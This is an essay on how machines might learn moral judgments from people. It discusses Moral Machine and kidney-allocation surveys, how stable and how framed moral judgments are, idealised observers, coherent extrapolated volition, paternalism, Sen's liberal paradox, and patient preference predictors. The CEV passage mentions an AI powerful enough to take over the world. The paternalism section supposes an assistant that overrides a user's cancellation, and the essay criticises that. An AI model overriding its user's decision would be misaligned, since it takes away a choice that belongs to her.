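A German government commission published ethical rules for self-driving cars in 2017. Awad and colleagues report that Rule 7, which puts human life above animal life, agrees with their results. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but it prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age. That prohibition clashes with one of the strongest preferences in their data, which is for sparing the young. They warn that officials who follow the rule will have to explain it and should expect a strong backlash when a car kills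 children in such a dilemma, but they don't conclude that Germany should change it.

The clash doesn't show that the rule is wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad described the experiment's original purpose as purely descriptive, and criticises later work for using the data as a standard for whether a car acts morally. The website measured how features influenced people's choices, including any influence that came from illegitimate bias.

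It may not even show that the public disagrees with the rule. Visitors to the website had to choose which group to kill and couldn't ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men. But when others could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Given the same option for children and elderly people, about 80% chose equal treatment.

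Awad and colleagues replied that the wording made equality attractive, because it was the only one of the three options that didn't mention killing. An equally accurate wording would be that a car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Most of these answers agreed with the visitors' earlier choices, including a clear preference for the young. The exception was social status, where visitors' choices had favoured characters of higher status but they most often set the slider to equal treatment.

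So people seem to disown the influence of status, and the German rule and the disowning test give the same result on status. The evidence on age is mixed. Bigman and Gray's wording may have pushed people towards equality, but the sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's own choices, which may have biased the answers towards those choices.

### Biases that most people share

People can only reject biases they recognise. If researchers had asked Swiss men in 1959 which features should decide who may vote, most would presumably have listed sex as relevant. Artificial Improved Democracy would then have kept sex in the model, and the majority's approval would have made the result look more respectable.

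Citizenship may be a present-day example. In the ventilator survey, 41% of participants thought that being a UK citizen should count in a patient's favour, and 55% thought it shouldn't count either way. Everyone in the sample lived in the UK, so the survey didn't ask anyone who might fall ill while visiting. Drinking may be another example. Neuroscience News' *Public Favors Some Organ Recipients Over Others* summarises an American study in which participants favoured patients with genetic kidney failure over those with alcohol use disorder, though most people now accept that addiction is a medical condition. Freedman and colleagues' respondents said, by 53 to 5, that health behaviour should count, so a filter that follows their answers keeps the penalty for drinking. Holding heavy drinkers responsible for their condition may be fair or may be a prejudice against ill people, and we can't tell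 which from the count.

The best reply is that people often condemn influences on their own judgment. The sliders for social status are good evidence of this. Visitors could have ignored status and decided by the other differences between the groups, but status still influenced their choices, and when they could say how much it should matter, many rejected it. The figures on men and women are weaker evidence, because even a person who thinks sex is irrelevant has to pick someone. Some people may also have rejected status only because doing so sounded better. But a hospital has to defend its choices to patients in public, so the standards people are willing to state in public matter too.

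The reply works for biases that people share in practice but reject in principle, but not for the Swiss voters, who would have defended the influence of sex if asked. In such cases, a hospital could at least ask the people who stand to lose. If most recovering alcoholics thought the penalty for drinking was unfair, and could say why, the hospital would have a reason to reconsider it, even though their answers would hardly affect a survey of the general public. If they accepted the penalty, that wouldn't prove it was fair, because people can accept a prejudice against themselves, as poorer visitors to the Moral Machine may have done when they spared richer characters.

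### When the filter becomes the designer's own view

If the designer removes race because most respondents say it shouldn't count, she is still combining other people's judgments. She is letting their votes on features overrule their votes on patients. But if she would have removed race even if most respondents had wanted it to count, her decision doesn't depend on the survey.

Freedman's thesis says that "morality is not determined by popular vote" and that it would be immoral for an algorithm to consider race, so a separate system should stop the algorithm from learning people's racial bias. Excluding race regardless of how people answer is a moral judgment by the designer, and a good one. A hospital that follows an anti-discrimination law also excludes race regardless of the survey results, but in that case lawmakers made the judgment.

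Designers can also impose their views without meaning to. Freedman and colleagues used a kind of majority vote, keeping only features that more people wanted to include than leave out. They then cut the list to the top three because mentions dropped from 44 for general health to 18 for dependents. Dependents had passed the vote by 18 to 5, but this cut removed them, so a patient's children had no effect on the scores. This was reasonable for a small demonstration, but in a real system, parents might object that people hadn't thought of children when they answered. In *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, British patients gave dependents one of the lowest ratings but repeatedly brought them up in interviews.

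Kevin Baum and Slavkovik treat identifying the morally relevant features as the first part of moral evaluation, before weighing them against each other. A designer who edits the list of features therefore makes moral choices, as does anyone who designs a poll. But she can distinguish between the features she removed because respondents rejected them and those she would have removed anyway, and publish her reasons for removing the second group. A patient who thought the hospital was wrong to ignore his age could then see whether he needed better survey evidence or a better moral argument.

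## Do recorded answers show what people would judge on reflection?

Whether a machine follows the majority or one surgeon, it learns from answers people gave on a particular day. If those people would answer differently next week, or after learning more about the patients, the designer has to decide which answers the machine should follow.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which somebody could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether that person should do it. About a week later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale, switching between "should" and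 "should not". The average reversal covered about half the scale, so most reversals were not just small shifts around the midpoint. About 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments.

Reversing a judgment would be fine if people had thought it over and changed their minds. To find out whether they had, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought the participants back for a third round, which 241 completed properly. A change made for a good reason should usually last, but people who had reversed a judgment the first time were more likely to reverse it again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

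People's judgments about who should get a kidney also change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two patients at a time in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs came up in every session. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants made their usual choice over 99% of the time on average when the choice was easy, but only 86% to 88% of the time in three pairs that divided the group. In one of these three pairs, the first patient was underweight, would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years.

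Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes in people's answers. For that pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They also changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority, so some may have been indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves won't be indifferent to who is chosen.

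They also fitted a model to each person's answers from each session, and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all 5.76 million possible pairs:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The same person on two different days | 80% |
| Two different people | 73% |
| A simulated person who always follows one fixed rule, on two different days | 89% |

The simulated person in the last row never changes, which shows that some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to so few answers. People agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. Their comparison probably understates the difference, because they fitted each model in the first row to one session and each model in the second row to all of a person's sessions. If they had used one session for every model, different people's models would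 probably have agreed less than 73% of the time.

Random changes in answers are a bigger problem for a machine that follows one person than for one that follows a majority. Suppose 60% of a large population would choose a certain patient on reflection, but everyone gives the opposite of their considered answer 14% of the time. A survey would find about 57% support for that patient, which is still a majority. The surgeon's model has no other people's answers to cancel out his lapses, so he needs to answer the same questions several times. Even then, a model that had learned his usual choices perfectly would mispredict some of his answers. For the three hard pairs, such a model would have predicted the average participant's answers correctly 86% to 88% of the time.

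### Wording and order

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, to measure how much people's moral judgments change when the same outcome is described in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer studies that find an effect, the difference was 0.22 standard deviations. An effect of that size would turn an even split into roughly 59 to 41.

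Comparing two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their own answer, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect within the same people. They conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. If a change of wording reverses the verdicts of nine people out of a hundred, and the question has a correct answer, then each of the nine is wrong under one of the wordings, but the other 91 may be right under both.

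People's answers also depend on the order in which they consider cases. They tend to judge a normally acceptable act more harshly if they have just considered an unacceptable one, but what they considered beforehand hardly changes their judgment of the unacceptable act.

*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies with 719 participants that people's view of which of two acts is more moral can reverse, depending on how they give their judgment and whether they consider the acts separately or together. Most of the kidney surveys show two patients side by side, so people might rank the patients differently if they rated each one alone.

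Seth Baum gives an extreme example of how much the measurement method can affect the results. He cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit next year counts for more than the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of this range reflects differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum thinks much of it comes from the measurement procedures.

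### Asking people for their reasons

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney study, with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired, or they might have worked out what mattered to them. A designer should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues say that people's choices alone can't show which it was.

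*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* addresses this question through online interviews with 20 members of the American public, conducted between January and July 2024. The researchers asked each participant to imagine being on a hospital committee that was designing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features of patients should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their reasons. In the first pair, two features that the participant had called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' hard cases, and participants split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on them.

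Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but began to treat it as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their choice.

The interviews also showed that half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum, so a simple model can mispredict their judgments. For example, one participant cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. A model that adds the same amount for each child would mispredict this person's judgments, however many answers it had. Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients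 were similar in other ways.

People's reasons can suggest what might change their minds. One participant wanted to give patients with dependents somewhat higher priority because other lives depend on theirs. Another objected that having dependents doesn't mean a patient will take care of the kidney. That is partly a factual claim, so evidence about how well parents look after their transplants might change this person's view. The same evidence probably wouldn't sway someone who thinks this priority is unfair to people without children.

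This study was small, its participants had no responsibility for real patients, and the reasons people give may not be the ones behind their answers. An interview may also create a judgment rather than reveal one they already held. The researchers see some value in that, since a view someone has talked through may represent them better than a quick click.

### Can language models predict moral judgments?

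A language model can learn from explanations and conversations, so it might avoid some of the problems of weighted sums. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested what a model could learn about 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for a month, averaging about 159 messages each. The model predicted how each person would answer a 57-question survey about values such as tradition and self-direction. Its predictions matched people's answers moderately well, but tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

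By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. A moderate match doesn't seem to justify that much confidence, and Yun and colleagues warn that a system could mislead people by appearing to understand them. The survey measured general values, which don't determine what someone would say about a particular case. For example, two people who value tradition equally could easily choose different patients to receive a kidney.

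Keswani and colleagues tested how well models predict people's actual kidney choices. They trained the language model GPT-2 on half of everyone's answers pooled together, and a separate small neural network on each person's answers. The individual networks made fewer mistakes, both for people who answered consistently and for people who didn't. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models, so this result is better evidence of the accuracy lost by using one model for everybody than of what language models can do.

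One type of individual network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 who were stable in both respects. Its predictions for the unstable group also usually got worse the further a question came after training. A hospital that used such a model would need to keep updating it, and the model would predict some surgeons' judgments much better than others'.

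For group judgments, Yun and colleagues cite the ETHICS benchmark, which tests whether models can predict moral judgments that most people share. The paper that introduced it reported that models at the time had a promising but incomplete ability to do this. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about kidney cases that split people 60 to 40. A model could also predict that split exactly and still be unable to predict which side the surgeon is on.

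### Ideal observers and informed opinion

All these tests compare a prediction with what somebody actually said, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to predict what people would say if they weren't ignorant, confused or biased. They compare moral judgment to speech. A tired speaker may make grammatical mistakes in her own language, but linguists don't conclude that she doesn't know its grammar. Similarly, the surgeon's choice at 3 a.m. may be a poor guide to his moral views.

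The ideal observer that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use to test for bias comes from a theory the philosopher Roderick Firth developed in the early 1950s. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake or passions, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. For Firth, to call an act wrong is roughly to say that such an observer would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the disapproval only as evidence that the act is wrong, which makes disagreement easier to handle. If two idealised surgeons chose different patients, Firth would have to explain which one defines what is right, while Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg could treat the choices as conflicting evidence from two good sources.

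Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's main example of idealised public opinion comes from the US Supreme Court. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans knew little about the death penalty, and that better-informed citizens would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this claim, known as the Marshall hypothesis, in 1976 by giving people information about the death penalty. Support fell, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe the hypothesis as confirmed.

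Information can change the mind of someone who supports the death penalty because she thinks it deters murder, but it is less likely to change the mind of someone who thinks murderers deserve to die. People can also interpret the same information differently. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides reported becoming more convinced of what they already believed. People's informed judgments therefore depend on which facts researchers provide and how people interpret them, so there may be no single answer to what people would think if they were informed.

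### How a model could correct for ignorance and confusion

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose experiments to measure these effects. To study ignorance, researchers would give participants different amounts of information about the same patients, from none to a lot, and see how their choices changed. To study confusion, they would vary how much participants had to consider at once, by describing each patient with three, six or nine features or by showing many patients together. They would also vary wording and order, and use the results to predict what people would say if they had seen every version. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these suggestions rough and haven't tested all of them.

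Suppose 60% of people choose the younger of two patients when they see only the patients' ages, but only 45% of a similar group do so when they also learn that both patients would gain the same number of years from the transplant. If nobody switched towards the younger patient, the information would have changed the minds of a quarter of those who first chose that patient. That is enough to correct the majority verdict, which now favours the older patient, but it doesn't show whether our surgeon is in that quarter. The model would have to predict his answer from those of people who resemble him, and so partly follow their judgment, or someone would have to give him the information and ask again.

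Confusion is harder to correct. If a feature affects someone's choice only when there are eight others to consider, she may be confused, or she may think the feature matters only in certain circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The interview participant who gave waiting time more weight when other features were close did so deliberately, and a model that changed this would replace a considered judgment.

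The two corrections also conflict, because giving a participant more facts about each patient makes her more likely to get confused. Probably nobody in these experiments would judge with all the relevant information and no confusion, so the model would have to predict how people would judge in a situation none of them had been in.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed applying idealisation to all of humanity. His plan, called coherent extrapolated volition, was for an AI intelligent and powerful enough to take over the world. Very roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together", and would act on those wishes where they agreed. Volition covers everything people want, so it is broader than moral judgment, but Seth Baum discusses the proposal as a way for a machine to get its ethics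 from people.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, a minority's idealised preference could outweigh the majority's. Baum quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also quotes two other supporters, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who hope that reflection would remove contradictions within each person's current preferences. An environmentalist who drives fast, for example, would presumably either drive more slowly or worry less about pollution.

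Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that having children is wrong. Benatar thinks it is bad to harm people by bringing them into existence, but not good to benefit them that way. On this view, procreation can be bad but never good, so humanity should die out after the present generation. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want this before he took up moral philosophy. If so, careful thought led him from a sensible view to a terrible one. Baum adds that moral philosophers tend to follow particular intuitions to extreme conclusions.

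A supporter of Yudkowsky's plan could reply that Benatar is one man, and that the AI would act only on conclusions people shared after reflection. Baum accepts that few philosophers may agree with Benatar, and that perhaps nobody yet knows whether such cases are common. The supporter could add that Benatar isn't an idealised reasoner, and might find a mistake in his argument if he knew more and were more intelligent.

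She might also ask how Baum knows that Benatar's later view is worse. Baum criticised the wisdom of crowds for needing a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and his own objection likewise needs one that doesn't come from reflection. This point is fair but limited, because most people are more confident that humanity shouldn't die out than they are of any premise about procreation, so they could reasonably treat Benatar's conclusion as a sign of a mistake in his argument. Good reflection can mean giving up a principle because its consequences are unacceptable. The designers would then have to decide how firmly the AI should hold to common sense when an argument goes against it, and different choices could lead to very different futures.

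Baum also objects that people might reach different conclusions alone and in groups. Yudkowsky prefers to imagine people developing together, because he expects social life to make them nicer than they would be if they decided everything "alone in a padded cell". Baum replies that groups have their own failings, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. The surgeon might decide on his own that age shouldn't matter, but decide after long discussions with his colleagues that younger patients should come first. Both would be his views on reflection, and it isn't obvious which the machine should use. The designers must also choose how long the process should run, and what to do about any contradictions that remain.

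The best reply is probably to try several kinds of reflection and act only when they lead to the same judgment. This fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on coherence, and it would work well for an AI that can safely do nothing when the judgments differ. It is less useful to a hospital, which has to choose a patient to receive the kidney.

### Would idealised people agree?

If a surgeon disagrees with most people because he is tired or has a fact wrong, correcting for that should bring his judgment closer to theirs, and correcting the public's mistakes might bring their judgment closer to his. The kidney data suggest that removing day-to-day changes in people's answers wouldn't be enough to make them agree. Boerstler and colleagues modelled each person using all of that person's sessions, which should have averaged out many of those changes, but two people's models still disagreed on an average of 27%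 of pairs. Better information might reduce that disagreement, though the death penalty experiments suggest it could also increase disagreement.

Idealised predictions are also much harder to check. When a model predicts the surgeon's actual choice, the hospital can wait and see what he does. But suppose the model predicts that he would choose the 70-year-old if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial, and he chooses the 25-year-old. His choice doesn't show whether he or the model is wrong.

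If the aim is to apply the surgeon's own standards, researchers could run some partial tests. They could predict how he would answer after learning a particular fact, then tell him the fact and ask him. They could also show him a corrected verdict when he isn't busy, explain the correction, and ask whether he accepts it. His agreement would be some evidence that the correction fits his standards, but perhaps weak evidence. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which feedback influenced people's kidney choices, depending partly on its source. One interview participant looked forward to following a computer's answer without having to feel guilty.

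The further a model goes beyond what a person has said, the more its result depends on the modeller's guesses. Averaging ten of the surgeon's answers to the same question takes little guesswork. Correcting for a fact he didn't know takes more, and predicting what he would want if he and the rest of humanity had matured further together is nearly all guesswork. A hospital could limit itself to the smaller corrections and show the surgeon his usual choice next to the corrected one, with the reason for the change, so that he can reject any correction that doesn't reflect his own standards.

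## When should a machine defer to one person?

If the surgeon can reject the machine's corrections, he makes the final decision about who gets the kidney. He may be no better at moral questions than anyone else, so his reliability can't be the reason to defer to him. A machine might instead defer to one person because the decision is theirs to make, because they will live with the results, because their role carries authority, or because they have to answer for what happens. Whether the machine should follow the person's moral judgment, wishes or interests depends on which of these reasons applies.

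### What each reason supports

When a decision belongs to someone, a machine should do what that person wants, even if it is bad for them or they think it is wrong. Lynne, the kidney patient who cancelled her transplant assessment, was entitled to cancel it, and an assistant managing her calendar should have done so when she asked. Suppose she also believed that she owed it to her family to try for a transplant. Cancelling would then go against her own moral judgment, but the appointment would still be hers to cancel. If she expected to waver, she could ask the assistant beforehand to hold her to that judgment by reminding her of her family or waiting a day before cancelling anything.

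If the machine defers to the patient because she bears the consequences, it should serve her interests. Her wishes are then mainly evidence of what those interests are. She knows how much dialysis disrupts her week, but she may know little about life after a transplant. If her wishes seem to conflict with her interests, the machine can give her the information she lacks. If she still refuses, the decision is still hers. This is a weak reason to defer to the surgeon, because the consequences of his choice between patients fall mainly on them.

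The surgeon's authority comes from his role. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik think an institutional role or a democratic mandate can be a principled reason to let certain people block or shape a decision in shared systems such as medical triage tools. A role is a reason to follow someone's judgment only on the matters it covers. The hospital trusts the surgeon to judge which patient should get the kidney, but his wish to avoid a long operation shouldn't count. A parent's role covers what is good for the child, but within limits, and courts sometimes order a blood transfusion that a child's parents have refused. A patient has authority over her own treatment but not over the waiting list, so the 74-year-old woman can turn down a kidney but can't pass it on to her brother.

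The surgeon also has to explain his choice to the patient who missed out. It would be unfair to blame him for a choice that a machine made against his judgment. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) suggests that an AI adviser might not be the sort of thing anyone can punish or hold to account. This supports giving the surgeon the final say. The machine doesn't have to agree with him, because he can answer for his decision whether he takes its advice or overrules it.

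### Paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. An assistant would be paternalistic if it kept Lynne's appointment without telling her because a transplant would probably lengthen her life. It might be right about her interests, but it would be making a decision that belongs to her.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks anyone may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, Mill thinks people should warn him and let him choose. Lynne thought the doctor could be talking to somebody else, so she might not have taken in what he said. An assistant could reasonably ask her about that before cancelling. If she understood and still wanted to cancel, the assistant couldn't use Mill's argument to justify refusing.

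Appealing to a person's idealised judgment can hide paternalism. Suppose the assistant keeps the appointment because a model predicts that Lynne would want to go if she were better informed. Its developers could claim that it follows her wishes, but it has overridden the only wish she expressed. They could instead have it use the prediction to decide what to tell her, and then ask her again. It should act on a prediction without her answer only when she can't give one.

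Hospitals already have an order of standards for patients who cannot decide for themselves. Medical ethicist Georg Starke explains in TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) that a living will comes first. Without one, relatives or legal representatives try to work out what the patient would have wanted. If an emergency leaves no time for that, doctors act in the patient's best interests. Deciding as the patient would have decided is known as substituted judgment, the term used in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* Despite its name, this standard concerns the patient's preferences rather than her moral judgment.

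### Sen's liberal paradox

Letting one person control a decision that is clearly hers can conflict with something everyone wants. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a user who thinks nudity is intrinsically wrong and wants her phone to flag or block nude images. They argue that averaging many users' views of what is acceptable would violate her autonomy. Their liberalism condition requires that some decisions stay with individuals. It comes from Amartya Sen, who proved in 1970 that it can conflict with what everyone prefers.

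Suppose Petra and Luis both subscribe to a museum's newsletter, and this week's issue contains a nude painting. Each of their phones can show the picture or block it. Petra objects to nudity and would most like neither of them to see it. If only one of them does, she would rather it were her, because she thinks it would do Luis more harm. Luis would most like both of them to see it. If only one does, he would also rather it were Petra, because he thinks it would be good for her.

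| Who sees the picture | Petra's ranking | Luis's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1st | 4th |
| Only Petra | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only Luis | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both | 4th | 1st |

Petra prefers her phone to block a picture, and Luis prefers his to show it, whatever the other person's phone does. If each controls their own phone, only Luis sees the picture, but both would rather that only Petra saw it.

Suppose a program manages both phones and always carries out a preference that the two of them share. It moves from "only Luis" to "only Petra". But Petra controls her own phone, so the program must then block her picture, and neither of them sees it. Luis controls his, so the program must show him the picture, which returns it to "only Luis". "Both" isn't stable either, because Petra would block her copy. Every outcome violates either somebody's control over their own phone or the preference they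 share.

Sen's theorem generalises this example. It covers any rule that accepts every possible combination of individual rankings and avoids cycles, so that there is always a best option. No such rule can give each of two people control over even one pair of outcomes and also rank one outcome above another whenever everybody does. For the proof when the pairs don't overlap, let the first person control the choice between *x* and *y*, and the second the choice between *z* and *w*. Suppose they have these rankings:

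$$\text{First person: } w\succ x\succ y\succ z\qquad\quad \text{Second person: } y\succ z\succ w\succ x$$

The first person's control puts *x* above *y*, and the second person's puts *z* above *w*. Both of them prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*. Together these give

$$x\succ y\succ z\succ w\succ x$$

which is a cycle. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't need the condition that the ranking of two options ignores what people think of a third.

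The theorem doesn't show that personal filters are a mistake. Petra and Luis get into trouble because each cares about what the other sees. If each cared only about their own phone, letting them control their own phones would give both what they wanted. A designer could therefore ignore preferences about other people's phones. This is easy when the phones are separate, but it would be harder if Petra and Luis shared a tablet with their children, because what one of them allowed would affect everybody.

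Petra and Luis could also make a deal in which she looks at the picture and he doesn't. Both would prefer the result, but each would then want to break the deal. To enforce it, Petra's phone would have to show her an image she thinks it is wrong to look at, while she tried to block it. Most people would probably find that worse than leaving a shared preference unsatisfied.

People who share a preference may also still think that the decision belongs to one of them. Petra may wish that Luis wouldn't look and still judge that it is up to him. If asked whose decision it was, they might both say that each person should control their own phone. Unanimous preference is therefore a weak reason to override someone's settings on a personal matter, even though it sounds like the safest principle a designer could adopt.

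### An adviser that applies the user's own standards

Petra's filter applies one simple rule, but Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would apply all of a user's declared moral standards. The user would state her standards, or answer questions from which the software works them out. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they meet those standards. If someone who cares about animals asked it for a restaurant, it would check where each one buys its meat and tell her, "if these are your principles, you ought to go here". Unlike Firth's ideal observer, which would judge without reference to any particular person's principles, this adviser would give a Catholic and a utilitarian different answers. Users who haven't worked out their principles could choose a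 version that experts in some tradition had prepared.

The adviser follows the user's moral judgment rather than her wishes. If she wants a steak anyway, she can ignore its advice, so it isn't paternalistic. But Giubilini and Savulescu would limit how far it follows her judgment by having a panel of moral experts add basic filters, so that it never advised killing or stealing, for example. They accept that it would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, reply that principles conflict every day. A filter against racial discrimination, for instance, might stop the adviser from helping a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses.

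O'Neill and colleagues add that designers influence the advice in ways users can't fully reconstruct, at least by deciding how to present the options. They also distinguish between helping a user live up to her own values and making her morally better. A user whose values are badly wrong could live up to them without becoming morally better. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that the adviser might eventually use persuasion to help users develop better moral codes. A user who had asked only for help with her own principles could reasonably object to that, but she might not notice it happening.

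### A second opinion for the surgeon

The surgeon's model learns his standards from his past choices rather than from his own description of them. Unlike the general adviser, it covers only one kind of decision, and he has a recognised role in making it. Liu and colleagues also think a moral adviser is more realistic for doctors than for everyone, partly because medicine has established ethical principles and trained clinical ethicists who could help design it.

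Suppose, using invented numbers, that he has to choose between two patients, and that 90% of the time the model correctly predicts the choice he would make when rested and informed. At 3 a.m. he makes that choice himself 80% of the time, and his errors are independent of the model's. He and the model would then agree in 74% of cases, and about 97% of those choices would match his rested judgment. In the other 26% of cases, the model's prediction would match his rested judgment 69% of the time, and his own choice would match it 31% of the time. A disagreement would therefore be a good reason to stop and check, but a hospital that always followed the model would wrongly overrule him in nearly a third of disagreements.

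Individual models may do worse in practice than in the kidney experiments. Those experiments tested the models on people choosing between imaginary patients, so they don't show how well a model would predict a transplant surgeon's decisions at work.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

The evidence is better for models that predict what patients would want after they lose the ability to decide. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes Annette Rid and David Wendler's original 2014 proposal. Researchers would ask many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers to estimate what a particular patient would choose.

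Critics object that predicting a patient's choice from her demographic traits isn't really following her. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, decisions about her care should reflect her own values rather than correlations with race, age or social class. If most women of her age and religion would refuse a ventilator, a model relying on those facts would predict that she would too, in effect applying the majority's judgment to her.

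*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing a language model trained further on data about the individual patient, which could include her emails, her health records or interviews with her. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how it could help. The model might point to a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. His family and doctors could then consider how much weight to give the email.

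Earp and colleagues haven't finished or formally tested a detailed prototype, but other researchers have tested simpler models. TUM's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in health records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%.

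That accuracy isn't very high. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65% of the time. But surrogates, the people who decide for patients, do poorly too. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they rarely predict patients' wishes with more than 68% accuracy, even when they are close relatives. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment for patients with dementia. The Swiss study's comparison with partners is the most useful evidence, because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers. However, it covers only one medical decision, and that decision was hypothetical.

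Other trials are at an earlier stage. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which 15 people trained an AI agent to represent them in planning future care. The study examined how they coped with the task and what features they wanted, but did not test whether the agent chose correctly. A researcher at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, was preparing to test models on patient data, aiming to predict preferences correctly about two thirds of the time. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, a news report from October 2025, no hospital was then using such a system for real decisions.

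The Harborview researcher can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to say whether it was right. Earp and colleagues point out that even then the illness may have changed the patient's mind. They suggest testing predictions against healthy people's answers to imaginary cases, and on people who are about to lose the ability to decide.

Such tests should look separately at people with unusual wishes. Critics of the personalised model worry that it might default to the views most common in its general training data. It would then follow the majority while everyone believed it was following the patient. It could still score well on average, because most patients agree with the majority. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that further training on the patient's own data may solve.

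### Does the machine repeat the person's mistakes?

A model of the surgeon's past choices will learn his habitual errors as well as his standards. If he learned from an old textbook to underestimate how well older patients do, the model will probably favour younger patients too. Its agreement will then reassure him when it shouldn't. He needs a check from outside his own past, such as current survival figures or a colleague who trained elsewhere.

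A user who declares her own standards can have the same problem. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that their adviser would sometimes give her advice she found hard to accept, which would make her think again. A utilitarian might learn that her principles require her to give away half her income. She might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding.

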